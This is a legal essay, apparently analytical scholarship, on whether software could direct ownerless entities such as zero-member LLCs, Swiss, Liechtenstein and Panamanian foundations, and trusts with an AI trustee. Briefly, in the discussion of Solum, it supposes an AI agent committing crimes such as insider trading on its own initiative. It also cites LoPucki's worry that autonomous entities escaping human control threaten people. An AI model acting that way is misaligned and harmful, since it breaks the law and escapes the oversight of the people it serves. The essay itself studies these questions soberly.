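# Foundations, purpose trusts and orphan companies: could software direct legal entities that have no owner?

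## How an entity can have no owner, and three ways software could direct it

Nearly every organisation that holds property and signs contracts belongs to somebody. A company has shareholders, a partnership has partners, and a chain of holding companies usually ends with a human being. An ownerless entity is a legal structure in which no person holds shares, membership or any other interest that combines control with a claim to its profits and leftover assets. The best known are foundations, purpose trusts, and the shell companies through which banks turn loans into bonds. Each can hold large sums for decades.

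Founders have long used ownerless structures for charity, family wealth and finance. More recently, in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the American law professor Shawn Bayern suggested that a company with no members could serve as the legal entity for software that does business on its own account. How far the law allows this depends on what owners do and who does it when there are no owners.

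### What an owner does

Suppose Ana owns all the shares in a small company that runs an online archive of old maps. She chooses the directors and can dismiss them. She receives whatever money is left after the company pays its bills. If the directors take the company's funds for themselves, she can go to court. She can also wind the company up, which means closing it, paying its debts and keeping the remainder. Because she receives the surplus, she has a reason to use her other powers to stop directors from wasting money.

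Without Ana, somebody else has to do each of those jobs. The founding document can name the first managers and say how to replace them, for instance by having the remaining managers elect a successor. The surplus goes back into the purpose, here the maps. Whoever the document names, or a court or public authority, closes the archive. Suing bad managers is the hardest job to fill, because nobody is personally poorer when the archive's money disappears.

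Ordinary companies have trouble functioning without owners, because company statutes give owners tasks that nobody else can do. Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017), in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, give a Swiss example and a British one. A Swiss stock corporation cannot own all of its own shares, because it may not vote them and so nobody could vote at the annual shareholders' meeting. In a British limited liability partnership, a hybrid of company and partnership, the members have to authenticate the accounts. If every member leaves, the filings stop, and the registrar of companies may eventually strike the partnership off the register.

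### Legal persons, trusts and foundations

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, uses a deliberately minimal definition of legal personhood as the capacity to make contracts, own property, sue, be sued and perform other basic legal functions. This definition does not require consciousness or constitutional rights. Human beings are called natural persons, but companies are legal persons too.

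In English law, a trust is an arrangement in which a settlor hands property to a trustee, who becomes the legal owner but has to use the property for other people, the beneficiaries. In *Re Marshall's Will Trusts* (1945), the judge took the ordinary meaning of "trust" from a textbook, *Underhill on Trusts*, which defines it as an obligation on the trustee to deal with the property for the beneficiaries, "any one of whom may enforce the obligation". A trust is not a legal person, so if Ana put the map archive into one, the trustee would rent the servers and sign the contracts personally.

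A foundation does a similar job in continental Europe, but it is a legal person, so the foundation itself would own the archive's servers. It consists of assets that a founder has dedicated to a purpose, and a council or board runs it. Bayern and colleagues point out that a Swiss foundation cannot have members, so it has no owner from its first day.

Either structure may also have a protector, a person with powers over the trustees or the council, such as the power to veto a decision or replace a trustee or council member. Trustees, directors, council members and protectors are all office-holders, and much of the law on ownerless entities concerns who may hold these offices.

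### Somebody must be able to sue

English courts worked out their position on ownerless property in a dispute over a will. In April 1801 Ann Cracherode left the residue of her personal estate to the Bishop of Durham, on trust for "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he should most approve of. Her next of kin sued in the High Court of Chancery. According to the report of *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*, the bishop disclaimed any personal interest in the money. The family's lawyers argued that no court could carry out such a vague trust, because "liberality" had once covered combats between gladiators and wild beasts and might now cover an exhibition of pictures.

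Sir William Grant decided for the family in 1804, and Lord Eldon upheld the decision the next year. Grant's reason, now known as the beneficiary principle, was that there "must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* gives the practical worry behind it, which is that trustees can keep the money if nobody has standing to complain. Grant also observed that a power of disposition which no one can control "would be ownership and not trust". On this view, if nobody can enforce a trust, whoever is in charge of the property soon becomes its owner. Much the same applies when software directs the property, because somebody can usually rewrite the program.

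The leading modern case is *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), in which trustees held a fund for purposes that included good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. The Spectator's *Newspaper Trusts* (1952) described the litigation as a purely friendly action, meant to put the trust's validity beyond doubt while its principal founder was alive. The court held the trust invalid. As Morris (2020) explains in *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*, Mr Justice Roxburgh gave two grounds on which such trusts fail: they have no beneficiary to enforce them, and their purposes are too uncertain. The lack of a beneficiary was enough to defeat the trust, even though nobody in the case had misbehaved. Roxburgh was also uneasy about large funds serving purposes "which no court and no department of state can control".

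Later judges kept to this rule. *Re Denley* (Wilde, 2023) lists trusts that failed because of it, among them George Bernard Shaw's plan for a reformed English alphabet and a testator's gift for "some useful memorial to myself". A few exceptions survive, chiefly for monuments and the care of animals. In those cases the courts recognise that the trustee has an obligation, although no one can enforce it.

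Charity was the main exception, and it is why English law has had ownerless funds for centuries. Viscount Simonds explained in *Leahy v Attorney-General of New South Wales* (1959) that a purpose cannot sue, but that the Attorney General can if the purpose is charitable. Jersey Law's *The Attorney General's Role in Relation to Charities* traces this power to the Sovereign's role as guardian of charity, with the Attorney General acting on the Sovereign's behalf. A charitable trust therefore meets the requirement for an enforcer because the state supplies one. Courts also tolerate vaguer wording in charitable gifts, because the court or the Crown can settle the details.

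*Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969) left unsettled how closely connected to the property an enforcer must be. A company had given land on trust as a sports ground for its several hundred employees, and Mr Justice Goff held that the employees could enforce the trust. Wilde reads this as an ordinary trust with an unusually large group of beneficiaries. Morris reports a consensus that it was a purpose trust and thinks Goff was wrong to let the employees enforce it. If Wilde is right, English law still has no general way of creating an ownerless fund for a private purpose. Bermuda and the Cayman Islands avoid the problem through legislation that lets a settlor appoint an enforcer with no stake in the property. This creates what Morris, quoting the trusts scholar Lionel Smith, calls "a fund of property that is unowned".

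### Advice, instruction and office

Suppose Ana gives the map archive to a foundation whose only council member is Ben, though some countries require more than one. Each month the foundation has to pick a company to store its files, and a program compares the offers. This month it picks Northgate.

In advisory use, Ben reads the recommendation and decides. He can choose another firm because he distrusts Northgate, or just out of habit. The program may even place the order, as long as Ben is free to stop or reverse it. None of this needs new law. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) cites a standard American statement of agency law that treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, Ben makes the contract with Northgate on the foundation's behalf, even if the program places the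 order.

With a binding instruction, the founding document obliges Ben to hire whichever firm the program picks. Ben is still the council and still signs, but if he hires somebody else, he breaks the foundation's rules, and anyone with the power to enforce them can act against him.

When software holds the office, Ben has no role. The program is the council, and its choice of Northgate needs no human signature. For this to work, the law has to accept the program as a holder of duties, which is a much larger step than accepting its output as a reason for Ben to act. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee.

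Advice can gradually become instruction without anyone changing a document. After forty sensible recommendations, Ben may stop reading new ones. Bayern and colleagues foresaw this in 2017 and compared it to a driver's attention fading in a car that mostly drives itself. They suggest monitoring how often managers consult the system, on which matters, and how often they cite its output to justify a decision. These checks are sensible, but a court would still find it hard to determine when Ben stopped deciding.

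The range of work that Ben could hand over has grown quickly. AI agents can now browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts a user connects, which covers most of what the map archive needs in an ordinary month. They can also finish some paid freelance projects to a professional standard. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents on such projects, and the best one completed only 2.5% of them to that standard. Newer agents have done much better.

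### How a program's output becomes an entity's act

A binding instruction works because legal documents can attach consequences to almost any fact. The interest on a loan may follow a published rate, and a crop insurer may have to pay if too little rain falls at a given weather station. In the same way, Bayern argues, an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the states of an algorithm: "Agreements are isomorphic with algorithms". Bayern and colleagues call this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle. An entity's founding document can treat a physical system's state or actions as the entity's own acts.

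The map archive would need only one clause, under which, on the first of each month, it hires the firm whose name the program has written to a certain file. When the program writes "Northgate" there, the archive has chosen Northgate, much as if a board had passed a resolution. The program can be simple, since Bayern requires only that its output be verifiable, meaning roughly that a court could establish what the output was. Bayern's examples are a broker of cloud computing and an automated escrow agent.

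Bayern's main vehicle is the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form whose internal rules the founders can write almost as they please in an operating agreement. The recipe has four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
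4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

The software can then act through the LLC with no legal person governing the LLC from the inside. Outside law still applies, so regulators can prohibit what the LLC does, and the state can seek to dissolve it. The LLC also needs a way to hire a lawyer when somebody sues it, or it will lose by default. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer from the start, with the power only to defend.

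Most criticism has focused on the withdrawal in step four. Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. The statutes offer some support for this argument. A uniform act that states can adopt dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. New York's statute sets a limit of 180 days but lets the operating agreement provide for another period. Bayern's fallback is a pair of LLCs that become members of each other before the founder leaves both, so neither is ever without a member. This looks like a trick, but Bayern replies that the single-member company once did too. LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), instead fears that the scheme would work and thinks human survival may depend on rejecting its premises.

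Bayern has the stronger argument about drafting, since courts enforce agreements much vaguer than "do what this file says". It is harder to say whether the memberless LLC would last, because that depends on how much legal ingenuity a judge will accept.

A foundation avoids that dispute because it never had members who could withdraw, but the law may still require human beings on its governing body. German scholars object to a German private company (GmbH) without members partly because it would lack a functioning body to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues argue that software could fill that gap, but German law lets only natural persons serve as a GmbH's directors. Swiss companies and foundations also need human beings on their governing bodies, and a British company needs at least one human director. Getting rid of the members removes the people who could overrule the software or change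 its instructions, but it does not remove these requirements.

Bayern and colleagues warn that a Swiss court might treat handing every decision to software as unlawful delegation, and hold the human director liable for the program's choices as if he had made them himself. They suggest that the shareholder promise to cover the director's losses. An ownerless entity has no shareholder to make that promise, and Swiss law limits how far a company can cover its own directors' losses. Ben would have to find someone else to cover his, or insist on the right to refuse the program's instructions, which would make them advice rather than binding orders.

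### Four questions for any ownerless entity

The founding document names a council or a trustee, but who decides also depends on whether they may depart from the software's output, and on who can alter the software. Bayern and colleagues note that a programmer may have more influence than anyone else over such an entity while holding no formal role in it.

A beneficiary, the Attorney General, a public supervisor or an appointed enforcer might enforce the purpose. If Ben lets the maps rot and spends the money on himself, at least one of them needs standing to sue and a reason to do so.

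A rule may require a natural person in every office, or in one office, or it may allow a company to hold office. If a company can hold office, the rules for that company's own directors also need checking.

A creditor can ask a court to wind up a British partnership that has lost its members, and an American state can move to dissolve an LLC. Founders who want the archive to run for ever will try to limit who can end it. But Bayern and colleagues warn that once the founders have gone, nobody may be able to change the instructions either, even after the instructions have stopped making sense.

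## Civil-law foundations in Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Panama

In 1996 Brewster Kahle founded the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages along with books and music. It is an ordinary nonprofit, with a board, officers and employees. Bayern and colleagues imagine a founder with similar aims who does not trust people to pursue them forever, so he commits money to archiving software and wants the software to run the organisation without human managers. They call such an organisation a perpetual autonomous foundation.

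Ana's map archive could be set up as a small foundation, which would avoid the dispute over memberless LLCs. Some German scholars object to memberless companies because founders could use them to evade the law of foundations. Their objection has merit, since foundation law allows property to have no owner only under conditions on the foundation's purpose, the people on its council and whoever checks their work. Of the three countries, Switzerland has the strictest conditions and Panama the loosest.

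### A purpose that benefits somebody

The founder of a Swiss foundation must state its purpose in the charter. According to Bayern and colleagues, the main permitted purposes are charity, the welfare of a family and occupational pensions. A foundation may run a business, but it may not seek profit for its own sake. An archive open to the public easily meets these requirements. The founder need not name individual beneficiaries, and a foundation may exist just to maintain a public garden.

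Suppose instead that Ana's charter commits the money to keeping her cataloguing program running, even if nobody ever looks at a map. Swiss law allows eccentric and even bizarre purposes as long as they respect public morals, but a beneficiary has to be a natural or legal person, and the program is neither. So Bayern and colleagues think such a foundation may be invalid for lack of beneficiaries.

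Ana might find some support in the enterprise foundation, whose purpose is to preserve the business it operates. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court assumes that everyone with a stake in the business is a beneficiary. Ana could argue that the program's users are beneficiaries in the same way, though the argument fails once the program has no users.

Bayern and colleagues expect careful drafting to solve the problem. Ana would write that the foundation preserves old maps for the public, and the program would be how it does so. This probably works, but a valid purpose also gives the council a reason, and sometimes a duty, to replace the program. If the program starts losing maps, a council that keeps using it is failing the purpose, even if Ana wanted the program to run for ever.

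The cantonal commercial register reviews a foundation's charter before registering it, and the authorities may insist that the charter describe what the software will do. Bayern and colleagues see this as a real regulatory barrier. American law has no equivalent for LLCs, for which having a purpose is only a formal requirement.

### Three people with passports

The rules on the council prevent the founder from handing control entirely to software. Every Swiss foundation needs a supreme governing body, usually a foundation council (*Stiftungsrat*). In 2017, Bayern and colleagues cited Article 120 of the commercial register ordinance for the rule that this body's members must be human, and they noted that some scholars disputed it.

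Article 120 is still in force, and its present wording bars the register office from entering a company or any other legal person as a member of a governing body or as an authorised signatory. The article does not mention software, but the rest of the procedure excludes it. The founder has to file a declaration in which each council member accepts the appointment, and a program cannot accept because it cannot owe the duties of the office. The office then records each member's name, nationality or place of origin, and place of residence. According to *Voraussetzungen Personenidentifikation*, Kanton Aargau's guide to identification, the office takes a person's details from an identity document, including the document's number and issuing country. The office suspends the entry if details are missing, and a program has no identity document to supply them.

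Ana also cannot leave out the council members' names, because Article 81 of the *Swiss Civil Code of 10 December 1907* requires the register entry to include them.

The minimum of three members has a weaker basis, because the Code leaves the governing bodies to the charter, according to Foundation Switzerland's legal guide *Law & Compliance*. Bayern and colleagues took the number from a 2010 federal guide. It still appears in the *Musterstatuten* (2022), the model charter of the Eidgenössische Stiftungsaufsicht, the federal authority that supervises foundations working nationally or internationally. The model charter specifies at least three natural persons "or representatives of legal persons". One member with signing power must live in Switzerland.

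The wording about representatives does not seem to let a company itself sit on the council. A university could reserve a seat on Ana's council and choose who fills it, but the register would still list a human being. So Ben needs two colleagues, Clara and Emil.

The three of them may not have much to do. Under the model charter, two of them make a quorum, and they can meet by video as long as everyone taking part is clearly identifiable. They can also decide in writing unless one of them asks for a discussion. The model suggests two meetings a year. But some tasks always stay with the council:

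- deciding who may sign for the foundation
- appointing and dismissing council members and auditors
- approving the budget and the annual accounts
- applying to the supervisory authority, for example to change the charter
- directing the foundation overall

A founder who wanted no human managers would therefore end up with at least three, though perhaps for only a few hours a year.

### When the council leaves decisions to the program

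Using software for advice raises no special difficulty in Switzerland. Bayern and colleagues found no rule that stops a company or foundation from letting software make its management decisions, but they worry about the liability of the people who allow this.

A director of a Swiss company who properly delegates management to human managers is liable only for carelessness in choosing, instructing and monitoring them. Members of a foundation's council are in a similar position, but a court might not extend this protection to members who rely on software.

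Suppose the program moves the maps to Northgate, the cheapest option, and Northgate goes bankrupt and half the maps disappear. If the protection applies, a court would ask how Ben, Clara and Emil tested the program, what limits they set and whether they read its reports. Without the protection, the court would ask whether moving the maps was careless, and the council could not defend itself by saying the program made the decision. Under the model charter, members share liability only as far as the damage is attributable to each one's own fault and the circumstances. If Clara had asked for a backup copy and the others had ignored her, her position would be better than theirs.

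This is a prediction about how courts would reason, and the German-language guidance of 2025 and 2026 does not settle it. PwC Deutschland's *Danke für nichts?* (2025) reports an editorial by the legal scholar Koch, who complains that company law offers hardly any concrete help with AI. The Regierungskommission Deutscher Corporate Governance Kodex, which maintains Germany's corporate governance code, gives some practical advice in *Praxis-Impuls KI im Aufsichtsrat* (2026). It accepts that AI can find patterns and prepare decisions, but does not think AI can replace supervisory board members' own deliberation, critical questions and ethical judgment.

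Both works are about companies, so they apply to foundations only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for the commission's advice, because a German supervisory board also oversees other people's work. If a Swiss court took the same view, Ben could use the program's comparison of storage firms, but he would have to be able to explain why he accepted it.

Ana might try to relieve Ben of that task with a binding instruction. The charter sets how the foundation is run, so she could use it to require the council to hire whichever storage firm the program picks. This would probably work for a routine purchase, since a charter can give legal effect to a program's output. But the instruction could not cover the tasks that always belong to the council, which would still have to approve the budget that pays for the storage and notice if the program's choices were damaging the archive.

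If the program picks a firm that Ben thinks is about to fail, he breaks the charter by refusing and may breach his duty of care by agreeing. A sensible charter would let the council override the program's choice when following it would harm the foundation's purpose. With that exception, the program's instruction is closer to advice that the council needs a good reason to reject.

### What the supervisory authority can do

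Article 84 of the Swiss Civil Code makes the supervisory authority responsible for seeing that a foundation's assets serve its purpose. Most foundations therefore have a public body that can act even when nobody else has a personal stake. Since 2024 the Code has also given a right of complaint to founders, beneficiaries, creditors, donors to the endowment, and present and former council members, if they have an interest in the foundation being run according to the law and its charter.

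A recent case shows how far the authority's own powers go. In 2022 the finance administration of the canton of Graubünden began to question the running costs of a foundation it supervised, which supports cultural and social causes in one part of the canton. The foundation paid 15,000 francs a year in rent, 13,800 francs to a manager and more than 50,000 francs in bank fees. It also paid its council members fees.

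Two experts examined the foundation. The first called its administrative costs high to very high compared with the grants it made. The second also found the ratio unfavourable, but considered the council's fees reasonable and saw no grounds for supervisory measures. In January 2026 the authority nevertheless appointed an administrator to run the foundation alongside the council, whose members could then sign only together with the administrator.

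The cantonal high court, the Obergericht des Kantons Graubünden, held in its *Urteil vom 1. Juli 2026* (2026) that the authority had no power to do this. The authority checks whether a council acts lawfully, and it may not replace the council's judgment with its own. It can step in over a foundation's organisation only if it proves a serious defect, meaning that the organisation breaks mandatory law or is so unsuitable that it substantially obstructs the purpose or seriously endangers the foundation's ability to function. Even if the authority had proved a defect, it should first have issued a binding order with a deadline, and a letter threatening to appoint an administrator was not enough.

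Under the ruling, if a council has thought about a program and decided to rely on it, officials must accept that choice as long as the archive works, even if they consider the program old-fashioned or risky. Low running costs would spare the archive the complaint that started the Graubünden case.

A council that has stopped deciding is in a weaker position. The court described overall direction of the foundation as the council's task, so the authority could argue that three people who sign whatever the software recommends are not performing it. I expect a court would find that argument persuasive in an extreme case. But the authority would have to prove it, and the annual report and audited accounts it receives mainly show where the money went. If the minutes record that Ben, Clara and Emil discussed and approved forty recommendations, an official would struggle to show that they read none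 of them.

### An empty or deadlocked Swiss council

Suppose Ben, Clara and Emil resign on the same day. The program still has access to the bank account and keeps paying for storage, so visitors to the archive notice nothing. But the foundation now lacks a body that the law requires.

Article 83d of the Swiss Civil Code requires the supervisory authority to act. It can set a deadline for restoring the council, or appoint the missing members or an administrator at the foundation's expense. The register ordinance makes an exception for administrators, so a company can hold this emergency role even though it cannot sit on the council. If the foundation still cannot organise itself effectively, the authority must transfer the foundation's assets to another foundation with purposes as similar as possible. The maps would still exist, but the foundation that received them could switch off Ana's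 program.

A deadlocked council stays in place but cannot act. The model charter gives the chair a second vote in a tie, which resolves most disagreements. *Übungen Personenrecht* (Brugger, 2026), teaching material from the University of Zurich, describes a harder case in which two council members vote against every grant application until the foundation's work stalls. One of them may have a conflict of interest. Brugger thinks the two members' conduct tends to amount to a breach of duty. They would have to pay compensation if the other requirements for liability, including damage and fault, were met.

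Ana could write a clause requiring an evenly split council to follow the program's recommendation. This looks like one of the safest binding instructions she could write, because the human members would consider the question first and the recommendation would bind them only if they failed to agree. The clause would not help if members voted together to obstruct the foundation.

When insolvency is imminent, Article 84a of the Swiss Civil Code requires the council to notify the authority immediately, and the auditors must do so if they find the foundation insolvent. The program might notice the shortage of money months before Ben would, but he and his colleagues must report it. Where the assets or the purpose need urgent protection, Article 85 allows the competent authority to change the foundation's organisation after hearing the council. That power would presumably cover a clause that tied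 the council to a failing program.

In Switzerland, the founder of the perpetual autonomous foundation therefore gets part of what they wanted. The foundation has no owner and can last for centuries, and software can do nearly all of its daily work. But it also has three human council members, and a public authority can replace them.

### Liechtenstein: two members, one usually licensed

Liechtenstein regulates foundations in its 1926 *Law on Persons and Companies* (PGR). The legislature rewrote the law's foundation rules with effect from 2009. As the law firm Marxer & Partner explains, the PGR's general rules on legal entities also apply to foundations unless they conflict with the foundation's special features.

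The council of a Liechtenstein foundation needs at least two members, who may be individuals or legal entities, according to Chambers' *An Overview of the Liechtenstein Foundation*. Ana could therefore appoint two companies and no individuals, which would be impossible in Switzerland. The minimum capital is 30,000 Swiss francs, euros or US dollars.

The more important requirement for a human is in Article 180a of the PGR. Chambers' *Establishment of a Foundation respectively Filing of a Notice of Formation* explains that a council member with power to manage and represent the foundation must meet that article's conditions, subject to an exception. In practice, this member is usually a professional trustee or someone else licensed under Article 180a. A licensed trust company can fill the seat, but it needs a licensed person in its own management. If Ana appointed two companies to the council,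 one of them would normally have such a person in its management.

Liechtenstein leaves more of the supervision to the founder. According to the Liechtensteinische Landesverwaltung, the national administration, public-benefit foundations are among those that must enter the commercial register. They are also under state supervision. Ana's archive would count as a public-benefit foundation because it is open to everyone.

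If Ana set up the archive only for her descendants, it would be a private-benefit foundation and would not have to register unless it ran a commercial business. The council would only have to deposit a notice with the Office of Justice within 30 days of formation, certified by a lawyer, professional trustee or Article 180a licence holder. The state would supervise the foundation only if Ana chose this in the charter. Otherwise, it would be mainly up to the beneficiaries to watch the council and go to court if it misused the money. The court could then remove council members or set aside their decisions.

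Ana can also appoint a protector. The foundation's documents define the protector's powers, which can be strong enough to check the council or purely nominal.

A founder might also want software to act as protector. Software cannot be one, because it cannot hold a legal office, but the charter could make a payment conditional on the program's approval. This would be a binding instruction in the form of a veto. The charter would also need a rule for what happens if the program stops responding, since otherwise the council might be unable to pay anybody.

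Liechtenstein's PGR contains a business judgment rule (Jakob 2024), which suits council members who use software as an adviser. Such a rule protects people who make a reasonable decision on adequate information, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if the decision turns out badly. If Ben reads the program's comparison of twenty storage firms and picks one, he is probably better informed than he would have been alone. But if he signs without reading it, he may have made no decision for the rule to protect.

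There is slightly more scope for binding instructions than in Switzerland. The council must follow the foundation's documents and take the founder's intention into account, and for a private-benefit foundation no state authority routinely reviews how it does so. But the council must also manage the assets according to the principles of good management. Ana could bind it to the program's choice of storage firm, but she could not safely oblige it to let the program waste the endowment.

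A council of two deadlocks when its members disagree, so the charter should provide a casting vote or a third person to settle disputes. If the council is empty, a protector with the power to appoint members can fill it. Failing that, the court can appoint a temporary representative (*Beistand*) to act for the foundation until it has a proper council again.

### Panama: one company can be the whole council

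Panama modelled its private interest foundation on Liechtenstein's and introduced it with Law 25 of 1995. The founder commits at least 10,000 balboas (US$10,000), and the foundation becomes a legal person when it is entered in the Public Registry. It may not pursue profit and may trade only occasionally, but it can own shares in a trading company as long as the proceeds go to its purposes. If Ana wanted to sell map prints every day, she would put the shop in a company and have the foundation own the shares.

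In Panama, a foundation council made up of individuals needs at least three members, but a single legal person can be the whole council. The law does not require council members to be Panamanian or to live in Panama.

A Panamanian foundation must have a resident agent, who has to be a Panamanian lawyer or law firm. The agent countersigns the charter before registration and serves as the foundation's contact in the country. Panama's anti-money-laundering rules also require the agent to identify the human beings behind the client. The agent does not run the foundation and has no general duty to check whether it carries out its purpose.

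No state authority supervises a private interest foundation's pursuit of its purpose in the way a Swiss authority would. The founder can instead appoint a protector or another supervisory body. Powers suggested in the law for this body include demanding accounts from the council, approving some of the council's acts, filling vacant council seats, and changing the foundation's purposes if they become impossible or too burdensome.

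The founder and the beneficiaries can ask a court to remove council members, for instance for careless management or a conflict of interest. The judgment that removes them also appoints their successors. This works well for a family foundation with living beneficiaries who expect money from it, but badly for Ana's archive once she has died, because an ordinary visitor to the website may have no right to sue. If Ana wants somebody to enforce the purpose, she needs to appoint a protector and provide for that person's successors. The protector could also fill an empty council or overrule a deadlocked one if the charter allowed it.

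A foundation council can take advice from a program as easily in Panama as elsewhere. A requirement to follow the program also has a good chance of being upheld, because the law leaves most of the council's powers and duties to the charter and the by-laws. The council is still expected to manage the assets with reasonable care, so Ben would face the same conflict between obeying the program and protecting the maps. But unless Ana had appointed a protector, perhaps nobody could make him do either.

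### Following the companies to a human being

None of the three laws mentions software as a decision-maker. The three rows on software below are therefore inferences from the general rules.

| | Switzerland | Liechtenstein | Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest council | Three in supervisory practice | Two | Three individuals or one legal person |
| Company on the council | No | Yes | Yes |
| Local or licensed person | A resident signatory, in the model charter | Usually a licensed member | A lawyer or law firm as resident agent |
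| Who checks the council | Supervisory authority | Supervisory authority for public-benefit foundations, otherwise mainly beneficiaries and the court | Protector if there is one, founder and beneficiaries through the court |
| Advisory use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Binding instruction | Probably for routine choices | Probably, within good management | Probably, with few outside checks |
| Office-holding by software | No | No | No, but perhaps indirectly through a company |
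| Empty council | Authority restores it or transfers the assets | Protector or court | Protector if the charter allows, otherwise probably the court |

The council members of a Swiss foundation are human, so there is no chain of companies to trace. In Liechtenstein, the chain usually ends at the licensed council member or at the licensed manager of a trust company.

In Panama the chain of companies ends wherever the law governing the corporate council member requires a human being. If Ana appoints a British company, the chain ends there, because that company must have a human director even if another British company owns its shares. A Swiss company or a German GmbH would lead to the same result.

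Bayern argues that an American LLC can lose its last member and go on acting as software determines. If that is right, and such an LLC were the only council member of a Panamanian foundation, the program's output would count as the LLC's decision, and the LLC's decision would count as the council's. The program itself would hold no office, but for ordinary purposes the result would be very close to a foundation with software as its council.

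The scheme combines two legal systems, and a court in either could refuse to accept it. The doubt about how long an LLC can last without members also applies here. If Ana's LLC dissolved, the Panamanian foundation would lose its entire council.

Ana would meet practical obstacles much sooner. The resident agent has to identify the people behind the foundation before it is created, and would probably name Ana. A bank will usually want a human signatory before it opens an account. After Ana's death, the agent would have to name somebody else, most obviously whoever could still change the program.

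## Could an AI be a trustee? From Solum's 1992 scenario to AI trained on the settlor

A trust is not a legal person, so software that became a trustee would itself have to own the property, sign the contracts and pay for any breach of duty. A trust may still look easier than a Swiss foundation for software to hold office in, because no commercial register checks a trustee's passport.

Ana could set up an ordinary family trust alongside the map archive. She leaves shares and bonds to Ben as trustee. Her brother Felix receives the income for life, and after his death the capital goes to his daughter Greta. Felix and Greta can sue Ben, so this is not an ownerless entity, but purpose trusts take most of their rules about trustees from trusts like it. Software would run this trust, whereas in a trust to maintain an AI companion, the money pays for the software. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's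 Beneficiary Problem*, thinks the law most likely allows a trust of that second kind.

### Solum's three stages

When Lawrence Solum wrote *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), philosophers were arguing about whether a machine could really think. He wanted to know what practical difference the answer would make, so he imagined a court deciding whether a program could be a trustee. The scenario has three stages.

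At stage one, a program helps a human trustee run many simple trusts. It invests in publicly traded securities, pays the beneficiaries, prepares the tax returns and changes the payments when a beneficiary dies. The trustee still makes the final investment decisions and checks that the program keeps to each trust's terms, so the program's role is advisory.

By stage two, programs invest better than people, and trusts whose trustees override the program generally do worse. Settlors therefore begin to require, in the terms of the trust, that the trustee follow the program's investment advice. One trustee can now look after tens of thousands of trusts, signing what the program prepares and charging a fee for almost no work. If a beneficiary writes threatening to sue, the program identifies the letter, writes a report and drafts the note to the lawyers.

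At stage three, a settlor leaves the human out and names the program as trustee. She may want to avoid paying a human trustee, or fear that one would steal the money or override a good decision.

American law already let individuals, governments and corporations serve as trustees, so a trustee did not have to be human. But corporations have human directors, and Solum did not think the list settled whether an AI could be a trustee. He asked instead whether a program could do the job, and addressed two reasons to doubt it.

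### Who pays when the program loses the money

If Ben invests carelessly, he has to make good the loss with his own money, but a program has no money of its own. Solum calls this the responsibility objection and answers that the program could carry insurance, which might cost less than insuring a human trustee. The beneficiaries might also have a product liability claim against the software's manufacturer.

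Insurance would supply the money, but liability insurance pays out only when the insured person is liable. The law would first have to make the program capable of liability, and somebody would have to buy the policy and keep paying the premiums. So the reply supports changing the law, which is how Solum uses it, but it does not help a settlor who wants to appoint a program now.

Deliberate wrongdoing is harder to deal with, because insurance may not cover it and nobody can jail a program. Solum replies that if punishment is meant to deter, a program that cannot steal does not need deterring, and may be preferable to a human for that reason. He is less confident about other theories of punishment. It makes little sense to say that a program deserves to suffer, but courts already punish corporations, even though it is also unclear whether corporations can deserve punishment.

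The assumption that the program cannot steal suited the expert systems of 1992, which followed rules that people had written. Solum concedes in a footnote that a more intelligent program might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information it had gathered from other AIs. That footnote now matters more than the main argument, because today's AI agents work out their own steps towards a goal.

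### Russian bonds, fairness and lawsuits

The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, describes a settlor who tells his trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government. After the revolution, the new government refuses to pay, and a court will direct the trustee not to buy the bonds. Solum imagines a program buying more of them because they have become so cheap.

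This is one version of the judgment objection, that following rules, however elaborate, is not enough to exercise discretion. Another version concerns fairness. If Felix suddenly needs more income, Ben could switch to investments that pay more now but grow less, which would leave Greta with a smaller fund. A trustee has to be impartial between them, and no formula settles what that requires. Lawsuits also require judgment, since a trustee has to decide whether to settle and notice when the lawyers are running up their fees.

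Solum's replies mostly rely on careful drafting. The trust could have only one beneficiary, or allow investments on several stock exchanges in case one closes. It could end when somebody sues, or a human could take over during the lawsuit. The essay also warns against romanticising human trustees, who often make bad decisions in litigation. But no drafter can foresee every change, and a program has to detect that something has gone wrong before it can hand over to a human.

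In 1992 Solum did not expect AI to cope with complex novelty any time soon. AI has since gained much of that ability. A current language model with access to the news would be unlikely to keep buying worthless bonds, and it could set out Felix's case and Greta's about as well as many professional trustees. The judgment objection has therefore weakened considerably, while the responsibility objection has barely changed. The remaining doubt about judgment is whether a program running ten thousand trusts would get the unusual cases right, and whether anyone would notice if it got one wrong.

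Under existing law, anyone who may be trustee of a simple trust may also be trustee of the most complicated one, so a program would have to be good enough to run any trust. Solum considers a limited-purpose trustee, which could run only trusts with fixed payments, publicly traded investments and very little discretion. This might save money and reduce theft. But Solum thinks the law should not allow it if an unexpected lawsuit would leave the trust with nobody able to respond.

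Solum argues that a human who waits in reserve to take over from the program is not the real trustee. He compares the program to a friend who agrees to be trustee on the understanding that someone else will take over if there is litigation. If there is no litigation, nobody would call the unnamed replacement the real trustee. That seems right about who ran the trust, but the comparison fails when something goes wrong, because the beneficiaries could sue the friend for what he did before handing over, and they could not sue the program.

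### The rule against delegation

A settlor chooses a trustee for that person's judgment, so the law traditionally stopped trustees from passing their decisions to someone else. The Latin maxim is *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate). At stage two, Ben signs whatever the program decides, which seems to break this rule.

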